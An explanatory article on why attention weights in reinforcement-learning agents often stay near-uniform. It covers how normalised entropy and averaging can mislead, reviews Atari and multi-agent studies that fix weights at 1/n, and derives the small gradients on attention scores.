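# Near-uniform attention under policy-gradient training, and what attention weights reveal about the inputs a network uses

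## What does it mean for attention to be near-uniform?

Attention is an operation by which a neural network combines a set of inputs (the words of a sentence, the patches of an image, the other vehicles on a road) into a single vector by taking a weighted average. The network computes new weights for every situation, so training can in principle teach it to put most of the weight on whichever inputs matter at that moment. But in some networks trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward, the weights stay close to equal, and the layer does little more than take an unweighted average. This raises the questions of why training left the weights nearly equal, and whether equal weights mean that the network doesn't use the differences between its inputs. Answering them requires some terminology and a way to measure how close the weights are to equal, which is harder than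 it looks.

### From scores to weights

The standard form of attention comes from the transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Learned matrices turn each input i into two vectors, a key k_i and a value vector v_i. A third matrix produces a query q, which stands for whatever part of the network is gathering information. The layer then works in three steps:

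- It computes an attention score for each input, s_i = q·k_i / √d, where d is the length of the key. (Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors.)
- It passes the scores through the softmax function, a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j), which gives the attention weights. They are all positive and they sum to 1.
- It outputs o = Σ a_i v_i.

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. The ratio between two weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores. Attention is uniform when all n scores are equal, so that every weight is 1/n and o is the unweighted mean of the value vectors. In selective attention, by contrast, a few inputs hold most of the weight, and which inputs these are depends on the situation.

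A transformer layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices and therefore its own weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer. They acknowledged that averaging over positions reduces a network's resolution somewhat, and proposed multiple heads to counteract this, since different heads can average in different ways. Their layers also have a residual path, which adds the layer's input x to the attention output. So even when the attention output is just a mean, x still reaches the layers above.

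### Training from reward

In reinforcement learning a policy is a function, here a network, that takes in the current state and returns a probability for each possible action. Nobody supplies the correct action. There is only a reward, which may arrive many steps later and which reflects everything else that happened in between. Actor-critic methods deal with this by training two things together: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates the value V(s), the total reward to expect from state s if the policy carries on as it is. Write Q(s,a) for the total to expect after taking action a in that state. The advantage is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) put it in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, it measures whether an action is better or worse than the policy's default behaviour.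 The policy gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters θ, is then the average over sampled steps of

A(s,a) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s),

where π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a. If the critic expected 5 points and the action led to 7, the advantage is +2 and the update makes that action more probable in that state. Had it led to 4, the advantage would be −1 and the update would make it less probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is a widely used method of this family that reuses each batch of experience for several updates and clips the objective, so that there is nothing to gain from moving an action's probability far from its old value.

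That formula has no term for attention weights. An attention layer may sit in the actor, in the critic or in a part they share, but training changes its scores only because they affect an action probability or a value estimate. For example, in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Iqbal and Sha (2019) built a critic for games with several agents, in which the query comes from one agent's own observation and action, and the keys and value vectors come from the other agents. One of their games has four "rovers" that can't see their surroundings and four "towers" that can. Each episode pairs every rover with a random tower, which guides it by sending one of five messages. A rover's critic attends to the seven other agents, so uniform attention would give each a weight of 1/7. For the rover whose weights Iqbal and Sha plotted, training had shifted the weight strongly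 onto its paired tower, though no training signal identified that tower. As a uniform-attention control, they also trained a version with every weight fixed at 1/(N−1), where N is the number of agents.

### A number for diffuseness

The usual measure is the Shannon entropy of the weights, H = −Σ a_i ln a_i. It is zero when one input has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when each of the n inputs has weight 1/n. Because the maximum rises with n, raw entropies from layers with different numbers of inputs aren't comparable. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer for tabular data on one task with 4 input blocks and another with 35, where the maximum is about 2.6 times as high. They therefore divided H by ln n, as most work now does. The result, called the normalised attention entropy, is 1 when the weights are uniform and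 0 when one input has all the weight.

A value near 1 invites the reading "no preference", and that reading is often wrong. Take ten inputs, nine with a score of 0, and raise the score of the tenth:

| Score of the tenth input | Its weight | Weight of each other input | Ratio | Normalised entropy | Small-score approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.094 | 1.6 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
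| 1 | 0.232 | 0.085 | 2.7 | 0.968 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.061 | 7.4 | 0.823 | 0.922 |
| 3 | 0.691 | 0.034 | 20.1 | 0.564 | 0.824 |

With a score of 1, the tenth input gets 2.7 times the weight of any other, but the normalised entropy is still 0.97. Even when one of the ten inputs gets 45 per cent of the weight, the normalised entropy is 0.82.

The reason is that entropy is flat at its top. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) contains a short derivation of this. Write each score as the mean score plus a deviation δ_i, and let Var(s) be the average of δ_i². For small deviations the softmax denominator is about n(1 + Var(s)/2) once the mean cancels, so ln a_i ≈ δ_i − ln n − Var(s)/2. Put this into the definition of H. The constant terms contribute ln n + Var(s)/2, and the weighted average of the δ_i contributes −Var(s), because inputs with higher scores also carry slightly more weight. What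 remains is

H ≈ ln n − Var(s)/2.

The approximation depends only on the squares of the deviations, so a small preference barely lowers the entropy. As the last column of the table shows, the approximation is good up to a score gap of about 1 but badly off by the time the gap reaches 3.

The formula is more useful when rearranged to show how far the weights are from uniform. Near uniformity, each weight is roughly (1 + δ_i)/n, so the standard deviation of the scores is also the typical proportional distance of a weight from 1/n. That distance is about √(2(1 − h) ln n), where h is the normalised entropy. When h is 0.99, it is 21 per cent for ten inputs and 34 per cent for 280, so the number of inputs matters a good deal even after normalising. If one of 280 inputs has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the normalised entropy is 0.9994, although that input still gets 2.7 times the weight of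 each of the others, as before. A head that gave no weight to half of 280 inputs and spread its weight evenly over the other half would have a normalised entropy of 0.88.

So the definition gives no cut-off for "near-uniform", but some cases are fairly clear. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) reports a mean normalised entropy above 0.99996 on every dataset for one trained attention model, and above 0.99885 for another. (These networks classify brain recordings; they are not reinforcement-learning agents.) With ten inputs, those values would put the weights within about 1 per cent and 7 per cent of equal. In the same paper, fixing the weights at exactly uniform changed mean performance by at most 0.36 points across six pairings of architecture and dataset, and every confidence interval included zero. An intervention of this kind is needed to justify the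 claim that the remaining differences don't matter to performance. Entropy alone can't justify it, because later layers might in principle amplify a preference of a few per cent.

### How averaging makes attention look diffuse

Suppose a layer has four heads and four inputs, and each head puts all its weight on a different input. Each head is as selective as possible, with an entropy of 0, but averaging the weights across heads gives each input exactly 1/4, for a normalised entropy of 1.

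This is an extreme case of a general rule. Entropy is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. Gupta and colleagues warn that averaging attention matrices across samples first therefore overstates entropy. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) includes figures that show the same effect when averaging across heads. It compares two versions of an image network with 16 heads in its last layer, one of which had extra training terms that pushed its heads towards particular regions of the image. The mean of the heads' separate entropies was 0.884 for the ordinary network and 0.749 for the modified one. When the heads were averaged first, the values were 0.927 and 0.917. This reduced the difference from 0.135 to 0.010, so anyone who looked only at the averaged weights would have concluded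 that the two networks attend about equally diffusely.

Averaging over states can also make selective attention look uniform. This is an easy mistake to make in reinforcement learning, because an agent passes through thousands of states and a mean over them is the natural thing to plot. Within an episode, the rover's critic puts most of its weight on one tower. But the pairing is random, so a mean over many episodes would give the four towers about equal shares, and the critic would appear to have no preference among them. In self-attention, where every position in the input issues its own query, a mean over queries can hide selectivity in the same way.

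The practice is still common. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which applies attention entropy to language models that learn reasoning from reward, defines it on weights averaged over all the heads of a layer. This may be adequate for ranking tokens against each other, but a high entropy would be weak evidence that the individual heads are diffuse. A *low* entropy, however, is good evidence that the underlying weights are concentrated too, because the inequality runs in only one direction.

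It is safer to compute entropy for each query in each state and then average, as Gupta and colleagues do and as *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) does for image patches. Even then, a mean over heads can mislead, because an average of 0.5 could come from ten heads near 0.5, or from five uniform heads and five that each attend to a single input. In the table-reading network, one of the three heads fell to 0.21 at its most concentrated layer, while the other two stayed above 0.6 at most layers. Iqbal and Sha plotted the entropy of each head of each agent separately over training, with a bar marking the uniform maximum. They found that different rovers relied on different combinations of the four heads, which a mean over heads would have hidden.

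### Groups of inputs and the uniform share

Researchers often add up weights by category, to learn for instance how much attention goes to pedestrians and how much to road markings. The total for a group depends on how many inputs the group has. If 90 of 100 inputs describe the road and 10 describe pedestrians, perfectly uniform attention gives the road 90 per cent, and a bar chart of the totals would suggest a strong interest in the road where there is no preference at all. (Computing entropy from the two totals repeats the error. It gives a normalised value of 0.47, which looks selective.)

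Dividing each group's total by its uniform share, which is the number of inputs in the group over n, corrects for this. A result of 1 means no preference, and a result of 2 means twice the weight that equal treatment would give. The correction can reverse a conclusion. In the driving agents from *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026), for example, other vehicles make up 14 per cent of the inputs. In one model they receive between 3.9 and 6.8 per cent of the attention, which is less than half their uniform share even when a collision threatens.

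The count n should include only the unmasked inputs. Many networks reserve a fixed number of input slots and mask the empty ones, which sets their scores to minus infinity and their weights to zero. If a head attends uniformly to five real inputs in ten slots, its normalised entropy should be 1, which is the result of dividing by ln 5. Dividing by ln 10 gives 0.70, which mostly reflects how many slots were empty.

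### Attention entropy is not action entropy

In reinforcement learning, "entropy" has long had another meaning, the spread of the policy's probabilities over actions. The PPO objective of Schulman and colleagues can include a bonus for this entropy to encourage exploration, and Iqbal and Sha's training method has a comparable term with its own coefficient. When "entropy" falls in a training log, it is almost always action entropy.

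Attention entropy and policy entropy can move independently. A network may average its inputs equally and still choose one action with 99 per cent probability, or put all its attention on one input and remain undecided between two actions. An entropy bonus on the policy therefore does not directly reward diffuse attention, though it may affect the attention weights indirectly by changing what the agent experiences. Directly encouraging or discouraging diffuse attention requires a separate term in the loss. In a 2019 AI Safety Camp project, Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with PPO and added the entropy of the attention weights to the loss with a small positive coefficient, which penalised diffuse attention.

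## How often is attention diffuse in agents trained by reinforcement learning, and what does it cost?

Diffuse attention appears in some reinforcement-learning agents but not others, and sometimes in only some heads of a network. It is hard to say how often, because the evidence is a handful of studies, most of them from 2019 to 2024, in which researchers examined the attention weights of an agent they had usually built for some other purpose. None of them measured normalised entropy across many tasks and training runs, and most show the weights as heat maps or curves without giving numbers. The sample is probably also skewed, and may make selective attention look more common than it is, because someone who adds an attention layer to make an agent easier to interpret has more reason to publish a map with a bright spot on the enemy than an evenly grey one.

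The effect of diffuse attention on performance is easier to study than its frequency, because researchers can fix the attention weights at 1/n and measure how the score changes. The score barely changes in some tasks, but agents do badly in others. The difference seems to depend mainly on whether the task requires the network to tell its inputs apart.

Actor-critic methods have two losses that can train attention scores, the policy-gradient loss and the critic's regression loss. The regression loss is the squared difference between the critic's estimate and a target that combines the reward with the critic's estimate for the next step. If the attention layer is only in the critic, only the regression loss trains it, so even highly selective attention there is weak evidence about what a policy gradient can do. Much of the best evidence for selective attention in reinforcement learning comes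 from attention layers used only in the critic.

### Atari agents, where the policy gradient reaches the attention layer

Nikulin and colleagues report diffuse attention under PPO fairly directly in their 2019 AI Safety Camp project. They rebuilt a 2018 Atari agent with two attention layers between the convolutional layers (which detect objects on the screen) and the part that selects an action. They wanted the attention weights to show where the agent was looking, but they describe the weights of ordinary agents of this type as often diffuse. This is a practical problem because each location in the attention layer summarises a large patch of the screen, so even a moderately diffuse map covers nearly every pixel.

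Their remedy was the penalty on attention entropy. With a coefficient of 0.0005, the maps developed a few prominent peaks, and the agents learned about as fast as agents without the penalty. The penalty is very small. In a layer with 100 locations, for example, the entropy is at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so the penalty adds at most 0.0023 to the loss. BeamRider, one of the six games, gave no useful comparison because no agent learned to play it well within the 10 million frames of training.

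If diffuse attention had been holding these agents back, sharpening it should have raised their game scores. Nikulin and colleagues mention occasional improvements, but scores generally stayed about the same. Selective attention was therefore possible with no noticeable loss of reward, yet training on reward alone didn't produce it. The most likely explanation is that diffuse and peaked attention maps earned nearly the same reward. But the experiment doesn't show whether training failed to produce selective attention because the games don't need selection at this layer or because the gradient on the attention scores was too weak to exploit an advantage that did exist. The penalty also favors a peak anywhere, so low entropy alone doesn't show that the agent had picked out the right thing. The network was trained with PPO, but the project's write-up doesn't specify whether the critic shared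 the attention layers, so the critic's regression loss may have contributed to the diffuse attention.

A second Atari study from the same year found much more selectivity without any penalty. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 57 games with an actor-critic method related to PPO. Their network divides the screen into a 27 by 20 grid (540 locations) and has four attention heads. The queries come from a recurrent network that carries the agent's memory from one step to the next, so what the agent looks for depends on what it has seen so far. The recurrent network also produces the action probabilities and the value estimate, so the policy gradient and the regression loss both trained the attention.

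In most games, the agents trained by Mott and colleagues attended to the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the score display. In the two frames for which they plotted the weights of all four heads, one from Ms Pacman and one from Space Invaders, some heads were highly peaked and others were more diffuse. Diffuseness also changed from moment to moment. In Breakout, attention spread around the general area of the ball until the ball passed a certain point, then narrowed to a spot on the ball's path where the agent had to react. A single entropy averaged over heads and frames would not show these differences.

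They also tested whether the small weights mattered. They set every weight below a tenth of the head's largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and let the trained agent keep playing. Scores in four games stayed about the same, and they concluded that the agent mostly used the regions of high attention. This is convincing for the peaked heads. But a weight falls below the cutoff only if its score is more than ln 10 ≈ 2.3 below the highest score. In a head with near-uniform weights, no location's score is that far below the highest, so the cutoff removes nothing and the test can't show whether the agent was relying on the head's broad average.

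Three differences could explain why these agents became selective while the AI Safety Camp agents stayed diffuse. One is the architecture. Everything that Mott and colleagues' policy learns about the screen has to pass through four weighted sums, with no residual path around them. With uniform weights, each sum would be a plain average over 540 locations, which blurs the picture, though they note that a network can keep some information apart by storing it in different channels of the value vectors. Another difference is the amount of training. For the seven games in which they compared several versions of the agent, they trained for 2 billion frames, 200 times as many as in the AI Safety Camp runs. The third is that the regression loss definitely reached their attention layer. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't attribute the contrast between the two studies to any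 one of them.

The seven-game comparison gives some idea of how much selection helped. Mott and colleagues replaced the memory-based queries with fixed learned ones, so the weights still responded to the screen but no longer to the agent's memory. The median score fell by about half, from 541 to 275 per cent of human level, even though this is a milder change than fixing the weights at 1/n. Scores fell in six of the seven games but rose substantially in Seaquest, and Mott and colleagues attribute that gain to the game's enemies following a very regular pattern.

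### Attention inside critics and mixing networks

In Iqbal and Sha's system, where a rover learned to attend to its own tower, only the critic has an attention layer. Each policy receives only its own agent's observations, and the policy gradient never reaches the attention scores. The experiment shows that a network can learn from reward which agents to attend to, but here it learned through value prediction, which is a form of regression.

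In Iqbal and Sha's second game, Cooperative Treasure Collection, six "hunters" gather coloured treasure and deliver it to two "banks". They found that the hunters all used the four heads in much the same way, unlike the rovers. They attribute this difference to the hunters and banks sharing most of their rewards, whereas each rover-tower pair has its own.

A year later, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Qatten*, reported near-equal weights in a network that worked well. Their system controls a team of units in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit i has its own network that estimates the value Q_i of its possible actions, and an attention layer combines these into one value for the whole team. In the basic version this is

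Q_tot ≈ c(s) + Σ_h Σ_i λ_{i,h} Q_i,

where λ_{i,h} is the attention weight of unit i in head h and c(s) is a term that depends only on the state. The query comes from the state of the battle, and the keys come from features of each unit, such as its position and health. There is no policy gradient anywhere in this method. It learns by regression on Q_tot, and each unit takes the action with the highest estimated value.

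On a map where five identical marines fight six enemy marines, the heat map of one battle shows similar attention weights for all five allies. Yang and colleagues explain that each marine plays a similar role, so the team's value divides almost equally among them. Towards the end of the battle, when only one marine was alive, it received the highest weight. On a harder map with three Stalkers (ranged units) and five Zealots (close-combat units), the same kind of attention layer produced clearly unequal weights. Two of the heads concentrated on the Stalkers at the start and gave the Zealots almost no weight. Near-uniform weights therefore seem reasonable on the first map, but a heat map of a single battle is weak evidence for a general claim about either map.

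An older method, VDN, simply adds up the units' values, so it comes close to a uniform-attention control. These are the median percentages of test battles won:

| Map | The team's own units | Qatten | VDN (equal, fixed weights) | Independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 74 | 63 | 49 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 96 | 87 | 43 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 65 | 19 | 2 |
| bane_vs_bane | 4 Banelings, 20 Zerglings | 97 | 90 | 97 |
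| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows fit the idea that unequal weights matter when the units have different roles. Other rows fit less well. On 2c_vs_64zg, the team is two units of the same type, yet equal weights still go with a 46-point deficit. Qatten has other advantages over VDN, including the term c(s) and, on the last two maps, extra weights for the heads, so the table can't isolate the effect of attention. Independent learners, which combine no values at all, won as often as Qatten on bane_vs_bane, which weakens Yang and colleagues' suggestion that Qatten does well there because it only needs to concentrate on the four Banelings that decide the battle.

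Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained the policies with PPO, but the attention layer is again in the critic and is trained by regression. In one of their tasks, 24 agents in three teams of eight move towards their goals and incur a penalty for colliding with members of their own team. Averaged over 5,000 episodes, the agents gave substantial weight only to their own teammates and almost none to the other two teams. The use of PPO makes this result easy to misread as selective attention under a policy gradient.

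Averaging can hide selectivity but can't create it, so this result still holds. We can estimate its size by assuming that an agent spread its weight evenly over its seven teammates and gave nothing to the other 16 agents. Each teammate would then get 3.3 times its uniform share, and the normalised entropy would be ln 7 / ln 23 ≈ 0.62. The average can't show whether agents were more selective than that at any given moment, for instance by attending mostly to the teammate they were about to hit.

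Kapoor and colleagues then use these weights to alter the PPO update. When they compute an agent's advantage, they leave out the rewards of any other agent whose critic gives the first agent a weight below a small threshold. They take a low weight to mean that the first agent's actions don't affect the other agent. If attention were uniform, the filter couldn't separate relevant agents from irrelevant ones, because every weight would be 1/23 and fall on the same side of the threshold. The filter would either keep all the rewards, which amounts to ordinary multi-agent PPO, or drop all the other agents' rewards and leave each agent to pursue its own. They note a related limit, which is that the filter has little to remove in tasks where nearly every agent affects every other.

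### What does it cost to fix the weights at 1/n?

Iqbal and Sha trained their uniform-attention control on three tasks, with six random seeds each, and its performance relative to learned attention depended on the task. In Cooperative Navigation, a standard benchmark, the average reward per episode was −1.74 ± 0.05 with learned attention and −1.76 ± 0.05 with uniform weights. The control was competitive in Cooperative Treasure Collection but did poorly in Rover-Tower.

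Two of their other baselines help to explain this. In DDPG, each agent learns alone, and its critic has no information about the others. DDPG did surprisingly well in Cooperative Treasure Collection, so a critic in that game evidently gains little from information about the other agents, and it hardly matters how an attention layer weights them. In Rover-Tower, where each reward depends on one particular partner, DDPG failed completely. MADDPG, whose critic has no attention layer and concatenates all the agents' observations and actions into one input, performed well in Rover-Tower with eight agents, although it fell behind as their number grew. The critic in that game needs some way to keep the paired tower separate from the rest, such as selective attention, because a plain average of the other seven agents mixes them together.

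Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, fixed the weights in a layer of the policy. They trained the policy with PPO and used a separate network for the value estimate, so only the policy's objective trained the attention scores. Four predators hunt four prey on a 7-by-7 grid. A capture earns 10 points and takes at least two predators, and a predator that tries alone loses half a point. The predators can't see each other, so they have to coordinate through messages. At every step, each predator broadcasts a message and receives a weighted sum of all four messages, with attention weights that depend on what the sender and the receiver observe.

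The messages were lists of real numbers in one version and discrete, such as strings of bits, in another. Replacing the learned weights with 1/4 lowered returns much more for discrete messages than for continuous ones. Li and colleagues suggest that continuous messages can make up for missing attention weights by themselves. A predator with something urgent to report can send larger numbers, which then dominate the average, though they do so for every receiver at once. Bits can't be scaled up in this way. Averaging also makes some different sets of messages look the same. For example, 1000 and 0010 have the same mean as 1010 and 0000, so a receiver with equal weights can't tell the two pairs apart. Unequal weights would usually keep them distinct.

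This comparison is confounded because the policy in this architecture also receives the attention weights as inputs. The weights are continuous and depend on what the other predators observe, so they can carry information between agents in addition to the messages. Setting them all to 1/4 removes that information, which would plausibly hurt performance most when messages are limited to a few bits. In the discrete version, gradients can flow from a receiver's action back to another agent's computations only through the weights, because the step that converts messages to bits blocks gradients. Some of the measured drop in performance may therefore come from losing this extra information and gradient path, rather than from losing the ability to select among messages. A better control would average the messages equally but still give the policy the learned weights.

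The most recent of these controls comes from *Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets*. Villarrubia-Martin, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) trained competing operators to set ticket prices in a simulated market. Each operator's network passes information between train services along a graph that records which ones compete, connect or belong to the same company. An attention layer then pools the services, 18 in the smaller scenario and 63 in the larger one, into one vector. The researchers blocked the gradient from the actor, so only the critic's loss trained the pooling.

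The operators learned more slowly with uniform weights, but both versions converged to a similar revenue. With only three training runs per algorithm, a small difference in final revenue could have gone unnoticed. Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues think the graph layers compensate by building the relevant context into each service's vector before pooling. When they checked the learned weights a fifth of the way through training, the weights were not uniform. Operators attended most to their own services, whose sales figures they can see, and gave some weight to their competitors' services. The layer was therefore selective, at least at that stage, and its selectivity sped up learning.

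This is more informative than a control on a layer that was already diffuse, because the railway weights differed visibly from 1/n and the final revenue still hardly depended on them. In the supervised brain-decoding networks, the trained weights were already almost equal, so fixing them at 1/n barely changed what the layer computed, and performance hardly changed, as expected. Those networks are also evidence that near-uniform attention isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

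In the multi-agent controls, the weights were also uniform from the start of training, so the rest of the network had all of training to adapt, as the graph layers apparently did. Such a control measures whether a network can learn the task without selective attention, but not how much a network that has learned to attend selectively relies on doing so. Making the weights uniform only after training could reduce performance far more.

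### Does it matter which loss trains the layer?

Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues also tested a variant of their system in which the actor's loss trained the graph layers and the attention along with the critic's. In the smaller scenario, training with the critic's loss alone gave higher revenue and less variation between runs. In the larger scenario, the variant with both losses earned more by the end of training but was less steady. For one operator, revenue typically fluctuated by 944 from one step of the learning curve to the next with both losses, and by 622 with the critic's alone. They show no attention weights for this variant, so it is unknown whether the actor's loss made attention more selective or more diffuse.

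The answer also would not carry over to PPO without further work. The actor in this system learns from a deterministic policy gradient, which is computed from how the critic's estimate changes with small changes in the price. PPO does not use this gradient, so it has to use the advantages of the actions it sampled to estimate which direction to move.

Atari results also hint that the policy-gradient and regression losses can shape different heads. Mott and colleagues blurred small patches of a Ms Pacman frame and recorded how much the action probabilities and the value estimate changed. The action probabilities were most sensitive to the area around the player's character, where one head was attending. The value estimate was sensitive to the paths further ahead, which another head was scanning. If the regression loss made that second head selective, then even when the policy and value estimate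 share one network, attention maps may be weaker evidence about policy gradients than they appear. But testing what each head influences can't establish which loss shaped it.

Of the cases here, only the predators of Li and colleagues certainly had attention scores trained by the policy's objective without help from a critic. The difference in results between learned and uniform weights suggests that PPO can train an attention layer to do something useful, subject to the confound above. But the layer is small, with only four inputs, and Li and colleagues report neither its weights nor its entropy. None of these studies provides a strong counterexample to the idea that policy gradients leave attention diffuse. That would require a large agent that learned from reward alone, with an attention layer that was trained only by the policy gradient and became selective over hundreds of inputs. Language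 models that undergo PPO after pretraining don't qualify, because learning to predict text has already shaped their attention.

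## Why does uniform attention give the scores so little gradient?

Attention stays diffuse partly for a reason unrelated to reinforcement learning. Under any differentiable loss, including supervised losses, a layer that starts with equal attention weights passes little gradient to its attention scores, and the query and key matrices that produce those scores may get even less. Training can still move the weights away from uniform, and in supervised learning it often does, but sometimes only after a long period in which they hardly change.

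### The gradient on a single score

Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the attention output o, so that g gives the change in loss when o moves slightly in any direction. Raising one score changes every weight, because the weights have to sum to 1. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂a_i/∂s_i = a_i(1 − a_i), and ∂a_j/∂s_i = −a_i a_j for every other input j.

Since o = Σ a_j v_j, these terms add up to ∂o/∂s_i = a_i(v_i − o), and therefore

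∂L/∂s_i = a_i g·(v_i − o).

A score gets a large gradient only if its input already has a sizeable weight and a value vector that differs from the current output in a way that affects the loss. Under uniform attention, a_i is 1/n and o is the mean value vector v̄, so the gradient is (1/n) g·(v_i − v̄). Here are three examples with one-dimensional values and g = 1:

| Values | Mean | Gradient on the first score | Gradient on each other score |
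|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | −0.0625 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.019 | −0.006 |
| 1 and ninety-nine zeros | 0.01 | 0.0099 | −0.0001 |

Gradient descent lowers the first score when g = 1, because a higher output then means a higher loss, and raises it when g = −1, because all the signs flip. The gradient is small in the second row because the inputs are nearly alike, and in the third because there are many inputs.

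Bica, Ilić and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic, arguing in an appendix to *Improving fine-grained understanding in image-text pre-training* that with k inputs the expected gradient on a particular score shrinks as 1/k², or as 1/k in the rare case where the network picks that input. The two rates come from different terms of the softmax derivative. The diagonal term a_i(1 − a_i) is about 1/k, and each off-diagonal term −a_i a_j is −1/k². In the last row of the table, the distinctive input's score therefore gets a gradient of about 1/k, and each of the other 99 scores gets one of size 1/k². The mean absolute gradient over all 100 scores is 0.0002, or about 2/k², so their estimate is about right for an input chosen at random. But selection depends on the gap between the distinctive input's score and the others, and that gap changes at a rate of 0.0099 + 0.0001 = 0.01, or exactly 1/k.

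As the distinctive input gains weight, the gradient on its score grows because of the factor a_i. Suppose that gradient descent could adjust the scores directly, in very small steps, with g fixed at −1. With the four inputs of the first row, raising the first weight from 0.25 to 0.5 would take 3.6 units of training time (the number of steps times the learning rate). With 100 inputs, raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 107 units, including 51 to get from 0.01 to 0.02. A plot of the weights would therefore look flat for a long time.

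The gradient is also small when attention is concentrated on one input. If that input has a weight of 0.99, a_i(1 − a_i) is 0.0099, the same as for each of 100 equally weighted inputs. A layer that gives nearly all its weight to the wrong input is therefore slow to change.

### From the scores to the query and key matrices

In a real network the scores aren't free parameters. Write x_i for the representation of input i and x for the one that issues the query, so that k_i = W_K x_i, v_i = W_V x_i and q = W_Q x. Under uniform attention, adding up the gradients that arrive through all n scores gives

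∂L/∂W_Q = (1/√d) W_K C W_Vᵀ g xᵀ and ∂L/∂W_K = (1/√d) W_Q x (C W_Vᵀ g)ᵀ,

where C = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ is the covariance matrix of the inputs.

The covariance appears because all the inputs share the same matrices, and this sharing makes a large n less harmful than the formula for a single score suggests. If 50 of 100 inputs have a value of 1 and the other 50 have a value of 0, the gradient for each score has a magnitude of 0.005. But these small gradients all push the key matrix in a consistent direction, and the variance of the values is 0.25, the same as with two inputs of each value. If only one of the 100 inputs has a value of 1, the variance is 0.0099. Learning to pick out a single rare input is therefore much slower at the start than learning to separate two common types.

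Each matrix also multiplies the other's gradient. If both start close to zero, both gradients are small, and training starts near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss would fall if the two matrices grew together. A toy version has one query weight w_q, one key weight w_k and the loss −c·w_q·w_k. Under gradient descent each weight changes at a rate of c times the other, so if they start out equal, both grow as exp(ct). From 0.01 they reach 1 after about 4.6/c units of time, and from 0.0001 they take twice as long. In the full layer the covariance is part of c, so similar inputs also slow this growth.

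A network can have uniform attention without being at a saddle. If W_K is zero and W_Q is not, every score is zero and attention is exactly uniform, but W_K still gets a gradient of ordinary size on the first step.

### When the inputs look alike

When all the inputs are identical, C is zero and neither the query matrix nor the key matrix gets any gradient. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) proved in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that the expected squared gradients of both matrices are exactly zero at a layer where attention is uniform and every input has the same representation.

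The theorem assumes both conditions, so its relevance depends on how closely real networks meet them. Noci and colleagues show that attention at initialisation becomes uniform as the length of the key vectors goes to infinity, and their simulations with a length of about 512 came close to the theory. The other condition, identical representations, is known as rank collapse. Each attention layer averages its inputs, so a deep stack of layers can remove the differences between them. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that this happens very quickly with depth in transformers without residual paths. Noci and colleagues found that residual paths alone only delay it. Representations still align as depth goes to infinity unless the network scales down what each layer adds, in proportion to one over the square root of the depth.

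The query gradient shrinks even when the inputs are only partly similar. For random inputs that all have the same correlation ρ with one another, Noci and colleagues show that its norm is proportional to 1 − ρ, so at ρ = 0.9 it is a tenth of its size for uncorrelated inputs. The gradient of the value matrix grows with ρ instead, and with 100 inputs it is about 9.5 times as large at ρ = 0.9 as at zero. When the inputs are highly correlated, the layer can therefore learn what to extract from their average much faster than it can learn to stop averaging.

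Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, object that Noci and colleagues assume uniform attention without explaining it. They analyse softmax attention with random query and key matrices and orthonormal inputs (at right angles to each other and of length 1). The attention matrix is then the uniform matrix plus a random remainder, whose influence shrinks as one over the square root of the number of inputs. With enough inputs, even a single layer therefore turns very different inputs into nearly identical outputs. They also point out that standard initialisation schemes can push attention towards uniform as the layer gets wider.

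In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) don't assume uniform attention either. They work in the limit of very long sequences and find a sharp threshold in the size of the initial query and key weights. Below the threshold, each query spreads its attention over the whole sequence, and all the outputs coincide. Above it, each query puts much of its attention on a few inputs, which depend on the random initial weights. They call this concentration entropy collapse. For 1,000 unrelated inputs of standard size, their formula gives a threshold of about 3.7 for the standard deviation of the scores.

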